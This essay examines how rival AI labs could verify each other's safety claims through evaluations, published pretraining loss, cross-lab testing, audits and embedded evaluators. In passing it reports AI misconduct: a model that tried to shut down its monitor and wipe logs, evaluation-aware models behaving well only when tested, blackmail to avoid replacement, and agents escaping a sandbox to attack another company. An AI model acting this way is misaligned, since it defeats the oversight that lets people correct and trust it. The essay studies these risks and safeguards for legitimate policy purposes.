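Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models, and that it was less honest under pressure. These disclosures are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic publishes only favorable results, but a lab could admit to small regressions and withhold a serious one.

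A lab also decides what its results mean. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people. These are sensible reasons, but a lab that only wanted to avoid the threshold could give the same ones. A lab can also change how it defines its thresholds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reworded its definitions in its August 2026 report. The one for novel biological weapons now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else.

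Even when a lab publishes its conclusion and a summary of the evidence, outsiders sometimes can't judge whether the conclusion is sound. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a more basic request, that Anthropic disclose what it asked people and how long they spent answering.

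All of these tests and surveys leave files, and evaluations stay private mainly because the lab controls who sees those files. An outsider with the right access could check much of what the lab left out.

### Training choices: records that are hard to share and hard to read

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (September) describe the training data in almost the same words, as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Most frontier labs could write this about most of their models. If Anthropic changed its data over the summer, a rival could not learn how from these descriptions.

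The details matter because small choices in training can have large effects on safety. The tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning come from *environments*. If a flaw in an environment lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. Ball describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. They then gave it a hard proof while a monitor checked for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't complete the proof honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to get round its controls in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one. The model the researchers had started from did so in 0% and 2%.

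Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心, and some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty ones. A rival lab could know a model's size, its training compute and the date of the run without knowing that an environment was faulty. To enforce a pact that banned flawed environments, an inspector would have to review them all and spot loopholes that Anthropic's own engineers had missed. The inspector would also learn a large part of how Anthropic trains its models.

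Labs have a commercial reason to refuse to disclose some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. A safety pact makes disclosure harder, since the information is wanted by the competitors it would help most.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had unusually deep access and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. So even a rival that obtained the redacted pages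 might not be able to tell how much Anthropic's AI R&D had accelerated.

### Intentions can change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, once committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that critics were still citing the decision in November.

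Anthropic may have made the original commitment sincerely. A competitor that read the policy in January would have known what Anthropic had promised, but that information would have been out of date by March. Competitors could see the change because the new policy was public, but not the earlier period when Anthropic's managers were reconsidering a promise that outsiders still took to be in force.

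The company's position has moved since then. Amodei said he called for pacing in September because of AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Each move may have been an honest response to events, but such responses are still hard to predict. A rival planning two years of research around Anthropic's intentions would have had to revise the plan several times in 2026.

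Some stated intentions also depend on facts that nobody outside can check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". A rival lab could see that Anthropic hadn't stopped, but not whether its leaders still thought safe AI was possible or had changed their minds and carried on anyway. The leaders would also have a reason not to announce a change of mind, because their company would then have to stop.

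Better records would help less with verifying a lab's intentions than with verifying its evaluations. Board minutes could show that the directors approved a plan, but not that they would approve it again after a competitor's next release. On many decisions, such as when to release a model that staff are still testing, the lab may not have a settled intention yet.

### Facts that the lab doesn't know either

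Even the lab that built a model doesn't know some of the most important facts about it, such as whether it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect that it is being tested. The labels "observable", "verifiable" and "private" don't fit these facts, because they apply only to facts that somebody knows.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It is a problem because a model could behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. Models sometimes mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning, and labs can count these comments. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so it doesn't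 necessarily mean that the model thought about tests 30% more. In June, Anthropic reported significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

Counting a model's comments about being tested misses awareness that it doesn't put into words. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations was significant and "not always verbalized". It also found that the model's reasoning about being graded increased during training and was lower when people used the model for real work. So the model treats the two settings differently, but that doesn't establish that it behaves worse in one of them.

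A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the rest it misbehaves at the rate $m$ that it would show in real use, where it never suspects a test. The lab then observes a rate of

$$q = (1-r)\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{q}{1-r}.$$

If the lab sees misbehaviour in 0.1% of tests, the true rate is 0.2% if the model recognises half of its tests, 1% if it recognises 90% and 10% if it recognises 99%. The lab knows $q$ and has only a partial measure of $r$. (A real model might suspect a test and misbehave anyway, in which case the correction would be smaller.)

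This uncertainty affects comparisons that a pact might rely on. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit on four models that had gone through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan reads this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models are easier to align. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness of the four, so we can't tell from the scores whether it behaves better or is better at recognising an audit.

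Anthropic's researchers are looking for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model, and they have tried suppressing those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. Monitoring real use also helps, because the model is less likely to respond there as if it were being tested. But the situations that worry people most, such as a chance to seize control of a company's servers, rarely come up in ordinary work, so labs have to simulate them, and the model may detect the simulation.

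A disclosure rule cannot reveal a fact that the lab itself does not know. It can require Lab B to share its best estimate, but an honest estimate can still be wrong. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. A rival that had obtained a complete and truthful account before those incidents came to light would have been told that the risk was "very low".

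### What silence tells a rival

If Lab B publishes nothing about a test, Lab A might assume the worst, and economists have an argument for why it should. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. A seller with a good product will prove it, so buyers will be suspicious of anyone who doesn't.

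To apply this argument to labs, suppose that every lab has run the same safety test. Scores range from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and higher is safer. A lab may withhold its score but can't fake it. If nobody published, rivals would assume that each lab had the average score of 50, so any lab above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those labs had published, the average of the silent ones would be 25, so any lab above 25 would publish too. The next average would be 12.5, and so on. In the end every lab publishes except perhaps one with a score of zero, and rivals learn every score without any rule that requires disclosure.

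This argument assumes that publishing itself does a lab no harm. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) works out what happens when it does. Suppose that publishing harms a lab as much as losing 15 points of reputation, perhaps because the details would help a competitor. A lab at the threshold score $t$ gets $t - 15$ if it publishes. If it stays silent, rivals assume it has the average of all the scores below $t$, which is $t/2$. The two are equal when $t = 30$, so every lab below 30 stays silent, and rivals can't tell a lab with 29 from a lab with 2.

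The argument also assumes that rivals know the score exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops that assumption. Suppose again that publishing is free, but only three-quarters of labs have run the test, and a lab that hasn't can't prove it. Then labs with scores below about 33 stay silent, because they can pass for labs that have no result. Half of the silent labs are hiding a bad score, and the rest never ran the test. If 99% of labs had run the test, the threshold would fall to about 9.

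A lab's silence about an evaluation is therefore more informative for some tests than for others. If every frontier lab runs a well-known benchmark and Lab B leaves it out of its system card, Lab A has good reason to suspect a poor score. If Lab B designed a test itself and never mentioned it, Lab A doesn't know that a result is missing. Training loss is closer to the first case, since any lab that pretrains a model measures it. After OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs, some people called on Google to do the same. Google couldn't plausibly claim to have no such figure, but it could say that the figure is commercially valuable, which would be true whether the figure was good or bad.

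METR's October assessment has the same structure. Anthropic let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it, so readers know that withheld evidence exists. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the material would help other developers, applies equally to favorable and unfavorable evidence, so a rival can infer little from the redactions themselves. It can put more weight on METR's conclusions, because METR saw the redacted material.

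Lab B can also decide not to run a test that it expects to go badly. It would then have no result to hide, and a search of its files would not find one. A pact that penalised bad results without requiring particular tests would give labs more reason to skip tests they expect to go badly.

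## Can a private fact be made observable or provable?

Lab B can choose to reveal some private facts by publishing a figure, letting a rival test its models, or letting an outsider come in and look. Labs tried all three in 2025 and 2026. These methods can reveal a lot that satellite images and price lists can't, but they don't help with facts that Lab B doesn't know itself or plans that may change next month.

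### OpenAI publishes its training loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that labs could use this number to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which labs would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Labs now monitor models largely by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to that method (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve.

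To measure loss, a lab gives the model a text that it did not see in training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the lab records the probability $p_i$ of the token that actually came next. Over a text of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss OpenAI gave was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

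OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the old rate and about eleven weeks at the new one. A rival could not have worked this out by testing OpenAI's public models.

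The cause of the acceleration is less clear. The LessWrong commenter gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). It had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of text (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

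Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, the loss of its released models fell from 0.250 to 0.237, or about 0.022 a year. Using its best internal model from November instead, at 0.225, gives about 0.043 a year. So Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on which model we count, and OpenAI by about seven. This fits gw's explanation better than a sudden sevenfold speedup across the industry, although two labs and a handful of models are limited evidence.

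### Two charts with different scales

Only the shapes of the curves in the two charts are comparable, as Kaplan points out in Faisal's summary, because each lab measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's best loss is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732, but that difference doesn't show that Anthropic was ahead.

The units differ because the labs cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If Lab A's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens and Lab B's cuts it into 160, Lab A reports a loss of 0.8 per token and Lab B reports 0.5. The labs could remove this difference by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard. The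 same problem may affect comparisons within one lab. OpenAI changed how it cuts up text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports some concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this.

The difference in data is harder to remove. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to share with Anthropic. Code is also more predictable than a novel, so a model's loss depends heavily on the text it is tested on. The labs would need a shared text that none of them had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. The third party would have to keep it secret, because a lab that knew the text could train its model to score well or badly on it.

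If each lab promised only not to go below its own current loss, nobody would need to compare Anthropic's 0.225 with OpenAI's 0.732. But such promises would keep the labs in the order they were in when they signed, so a lab that was behind would have little reason to agree.

Even on a shared scale, a published number would not be proof. The charts are what Bull and Watson call cheap evidence, because either lab could have drawn the same chart with different numbers. There is still reason to believe them, since many employees know the true figures and Anthropic now has shareholders who could sue over a false one. But a lab that publishes its loss today has a reason to report a low one, which impresses investors and recruits, while a pact that limited loss would give it a reason to appear less capable. Honest charts in 2026 are therefore little evidence that labs would publish honest charts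 under a pact.

So publication makes loss observable to the extent that rivals believe the publisher, but it doesn't make loss verifiable. Pachocki admits that the figures also give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. 机器之心 describes loss curves as among the labs' most closely guarded secrets, because they reflect the quality of a lab's data, model design and algorithms. A competitor learns what level of loss is achievable and how quickly, which may help it decide where to invest, but the training data, the methods and nearly everything about reinforcement learning remain hidden.

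### Would a limit on loss slow anyone down?

According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki favours using loss because a single number captures a broad range of ability and doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmarks do. He also argues that loss can provide warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and that a lab can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and supports publishing it, but he objects to using it as a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

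His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis also found that OpenAI's scores on the index didn't speed up in 2026 nearly as much as its loss did. A rival can infer from low loss that a model is probably at least fairly capable, but can't infer from high loss that it is weak.

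How much this weakens a limit depends on how far labs can get with reinforcement learning alone. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this from models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did among the best such models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the frontier labs, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, and there is good reason for doubt, because these developers were free to improve pretraining, whereas labs under a limit would put all their effort into the methods that remained legal.

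Kaplan also thinks that labs could too easily make their loss look worse than it is. A lab could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train for an additional objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these changes has to hurt the finished model. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a lab would lose almost nothing by making it worse.

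Larsen and colleagues describe a cruder trick. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but since it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. Anyone would notice that. A smaller distortion would be harder to spot. Suppose that one token makes up a thousandth of the test text, and Lab B trains its model to give that token a probability of $e^{-50}$ whenever it comes up. Each occurrence adds about 50 to the total, so the average rises by

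$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 50 = 0.05.$$

A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then appear to have a loss of 0.73, which is above a limit of 0.70.

An auditor who read the training code and data might find this, and could train the model a little further to see whether the missing ability came back. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice egregious cheating, but they are less sure that everyone would agree on what cheating is. People could disagree, for example, about whether a lab has evaded the limit if it switches to predicting several tokens at once for good engineering reasons and its loss goes up. This is Hart's problem of defining "pure coal", except that here the relevant definition changes every few months.

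Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Labs would take smaller pretrained models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. He supports the objection with the alignment scores discussed earlier, in which the largest of four Claude models behaved best but also showed the most evaluation awareness.

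However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading the chain of thought reveals less of what the model is doing. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. He expects monitoring models to improve as well, and on balance he prefers the risks of stronger pretraining. He is weighing two dangers that nobody has measured well, and Pachocki could reasonably reach the opposite judgement.

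Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but less good than other ways to slow down. They share the worry that reinforcement learning could take labs a long way with existing pretrained models, perhaps as far as an AI that does research better than any human. Unused algorithmic improvements would also pile up, as they would under limits on the size of training runs. But even a temporary delay would give more time, and a first standard could be made stricter as people found its loopholes.

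That assessment seems fair, with a condition that they also mention. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether a lab has kept to the limit. The loss would be verifiable if an outsider held the secret text, ran the pretrained model on it and checked the training code for tricks. If each lab measures its own loss, its rivals have to trust the result.

### Letting a rival run the tests

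Lab A would trust a result more if its own staff had produced it. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each lab used the other's ordinary developer interface, and each relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its own models so that the other could test the models themselves.

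Anthropic tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini flattered users, helped with harmful requests, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as its own Claude models or better in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or Claude to help simulated users with things like making drugs and weapons. When Anthropic gave the models a strong motive and a clear opportunity, all of them, including Claude, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced.

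OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones and at not revealing secret instructions. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. On questions meant to lead a model to invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined much less often and got more of their answers wrong.

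Each lab reported results that favoured its competitor, which makes the reports easier to believe, since a lab using the exercise for marketing would have left those results out. The comparisons are still rough, because each lab had developed its tests on its own models and knew how to get the best results from those models. Another company's model might do badly on a test only because it works better with instructions in a different form.

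The testers also had limited access. Neither lab got the other's weights or training data, and neither tested a model that its rival used only internally. OpenAI's developer interface doesn't show the raw chain of thought of o3 and o4-mini, so Anthropic could see what these models did but not the reasoning they wrote first. The results were already dated when they were published, because in early August OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

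Anyone with an account could have run many of these tests. The agreement mattered because it relaxed the filters and gave the labs permission to run them. Labs' terms of service restrict competitors' use of their models to build rival products, and at the start of August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. A lab that depends on a competitor's goodwill for access may hesitate to publish a result that damages that competitor.

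By testing a model with its filters off, a rival lab can observe how the model behaves, but it would find that behaviour harder to prove to a decider. Lab A could show the decider its transcripts, but Lab B might reply that Lab A had picked the worst ones or used a strange set-up. The decider would then want to rerun the tests, which requires Lab B to keep the same model available. Lab B could also cheat by connecting Lab A to a better-behaved model than the one it sells, which Lab A would find hard to detect through a developer interface.

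Neither lab gives away much in such an exchange. Lab B reveals some of its model's weaknesses, and Lab A reveals its tests, because every prompt passes through Lab B's servers. Lab B could train its next model on those prompts. Training methods, internal models and internal safeguards stay hidden.

Labs could tell each other about their unreleased models, but competition law limits what rivals may share. American and European authorities can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information between competitors as collusion, or as evidence of it. Sharing safety results on public models is unlikely to cause much trouble, but sharing capability forecasts and release dates might, since a company could use them to decide how hard it needs to compete. Labs can lower this risk by showing their information to an outsider who passes on only a verdict, though lawyers would still want to review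 the arrangement.

### How deep does an audit have to go?

Companies already disclose secrets under strict terms when they have to, such as their books to financial auditors and their plans to potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI safety, with auditors who can interview staff and see a model's internals, how the lab trained it, how the lab allocates compute and what its managers decided.

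They recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI, though an auditor at that level can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors would see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only level 4 rules out serious deception, so for now a pact that relies on audits could fail if a lab lies to its auditors very skilfully.

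They also recommend that auditors set their own criteria instead of checking measurements the lab has picked, which would stop Lab B from running 20 private tests and showing the best ten. An audit's conclusion should also come with an expiry condition, because a change to the model or its software can make the conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An auditor who approved Anthropic's August model would have had to start again in September, and again in November.

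Labs resist deep access because it exposes trade secrets, so it matters how much access an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and their access to the model under audit. Access ranged from the model's answers alone, to the probabilities behind those answers, to the activity of the model's internal layers.

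| Audit task | Models audited | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and compute, more than access |
| Detect whether a developer swapped in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access above all, especially to the model's early layers |
| Detect a lie in a chatbot's reply | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to a first internal layer, then modest gains from queries and compute |

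For the first task, a lab could keep its model's internals secret and offer the auditor more queries and computing power instead. That substitute works much less well for the second task, which resembles the way Lab B might deceive a rival by connecting it to a better-behaved model. An auditor who suspects the lab of deception needs access to the internals.

More access didn't always help. When the auditors faced a kind of lie they had not trained on, seeing more layers sometimes made no difference or made them perform worse, while more computing power kept helping. These audits were simulated, mostly on models far smaller than those a frontier lab would sell, and a better method might achieve more with the same access. Still, they suggest that a pact should specify queries and compute along with access, because an auditor with access but no compute could find very little.

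Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which teams had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only prompt the model did not.

### Evaluators with desks

In an ordinary audit, evaluators examine a model when the lab says it is ready. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It says some of the worst dangers arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. These dangers also depend as much on the lab's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model that recognises the final test may behave well only for the test.

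Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development than a final test would have covered. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the outside inquiry that followed. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.

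Embedded evaluators are supposed to do better because they are always there. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that a developer should be able to show that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that monitors would notice if it reasoned about trying. The evaluators then look for evidence that would disprove each claim. This design is useful for a pact because a decider can rule on a specific claim much more easily than on whether a lab is "safe".

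Two labs had agreements of this kind by early December 2026. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, but gave no start date for them in its October update. METR's team of six has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

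On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine training, evaluations and internal deployment. That is roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. But OpenAI sets rules on what the Apollo staff may see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

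Publication terms also vary. METR publishes the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Apollo will publish reports on its work at OpenAI and has the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not do. That right is useful to a rival because, if Apollo finds no problem, Lab A can see whether Apollo was free to look where a problem was most likely.

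### What an inspection tells a rival

METR's assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic in October, published on 5 November, shows how much a report can reveal despite redactions. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, learned from it that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research far more than he had realised. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research entirely. He changed his view without seeing most of the evidence because he was willing to take METR's conclusions at face value.

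Some of the redacted information may also have got out. METR's chart of capability scores gave several models labels such as "Model 2" instead of names. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) complained that Anthropic had let METR share almost none of the relevant data, then tried to identify the models. Two shared dates with public models, so dprkay took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. Another looked like a Mythos model because of its timing and high score. These were guesses, but staff at Anthropic's competitors could make better ones.

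Inspection can thus make a fact verifiable while rivals and the public see only a verdict and what they can infer from it. The lab must still reveal a great deal to the evaluator. METR is in an especially delicate position because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could help a pact greatly by applying the same standard to both, which no lab can do for itself. But its staff would also know both companies' secrets, and each lab has to trust them to keep those secrets separate.

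How much the verdict is worth depends on the evaluator's independence. Suppose that Lab A thinks there is a 30% chance that Lab B is breaking a pact, and that an evaluator inside Lab B would discover a breach 60% of the time. If the evaluator always reports what it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a breach to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} \approx 15\%.$$

If Lab A suspects that the evaluator would keep quiet about half of the breaches it found, the same clean report lowers the chance only to about 23%.

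There are reasons to doubt that embedded evaluators are independent. The lab chooses them, gives them their badges and can decline to renew the arrangement. Evaluators who share an office with the lab's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger body of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Some evaluators also have other business with the lab. Accenture, for example, has been Anthropic's commercial partner since December 2025 and helps its clients use Claude.

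Anthropic answers that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably passes that test, since it is far too large to need Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to want Claude to have a good reputation. The right to publish is a stronger safeguard. If METR may publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, and can disclose whether redactions affect them, Anthropic can't quietly hide a bad result. METR also has a reputation to protect, because its reports are of little use to anyone once people think it hides problems.

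Brundage and colleagues propose rules to keep auditors independent. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and lab jobs. They propose standard contracts to stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body, modelled on the one for American accounting firms, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. These measures seem likely to help more than a promise of independence from either side, but they need institutions that don't exist yet.

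Evaluators also need resources and influence, not just access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack either, or if labs ignore their findings when deciding what to build. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Other evaluators can check a result by repeating the test, which is hard to do with a judgement someone formed over months inside a lab.

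Even evaluators who work inside a lab can miss a good deal. Apollo's project at OpenAI is about models that subvert their developers, so a clean report would not show that OpenAI had kept a promise about compute or biological weapons. Evaluators can read managers' decisions only if someone wrote them down. They may also miss a cluster of chips that nobody mentions to them, so a complete account of compute would still be useful.

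For now, the labs can also stop letting outside evaluators in. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI doesn't have to invite it back. If it doesn't, a rival that relied on Apollo's reports would have to judge whether OpenAI had something to hide or had just found the evaluators inconvenient.

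## Which safety terms can each kind of fact support?

A lab that judges a rival on partial evidence will sometimes be wrong. It may keep cooperating with a lab that is cheating, or abandon a pact that everyone was keeping. How often it makes each mistake determines how strong the incentive to cheat can be before a term fails.

Economists study this problem as a *repeated game with imperfect monitoring*, in which the same players meet repeatedly but see each other's conduct only through unreliable signals. They call an agreement a *relational contract* if the players keep it because they value their future dealings. A small model of this kind is enough to work out which facts can support which terms.

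### When the only penalty is losing the pact

We start with a self-enforcing term and assume that the labs review their pact every quarter. We measure Lab B's gains and losses in arbitrary units.

- $g$ is what Lab B gains, once, by breaking the term.
- $v$ is what the pact is worth to Lab B in each quarter that it lasts, compared with having no pact.
- $d$ is the weight Lab B gives to the next quarter. If $d = 0.9$, a benefit next quarter counts for 90% of the same benefit now. A low $d$ can mean that Lab B is impatient, or that it doubts the pact will still matter by then.
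- $p$ is the probability that the pact collapses if Lab B breaks the term.
- $q$ is the probability that it collapses even though Lab B kept the term, because the others misread the evidence.

If Lab B keeps the term, it gets $v$ now, and the pact survives into the next quarter with probability $1-q$. The total value of the pact to Lab B, $V$, is therefore

$$V = v + d(1-q)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{v}{1-d(1-q)}.$$

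If Lab B breaks the term, it gains $g$, but the chance of collapse rises from $q$ to $p$. A surviving pact is worth $V$ next quarter, or $dV$ today, so the breach costs Lab B $d(p-q)V$ on average. Lab B keeps the term if the gain is no larger than that cost:

$$g \leq \frac{d(p-q)v}{1-d(1-q)}.$$

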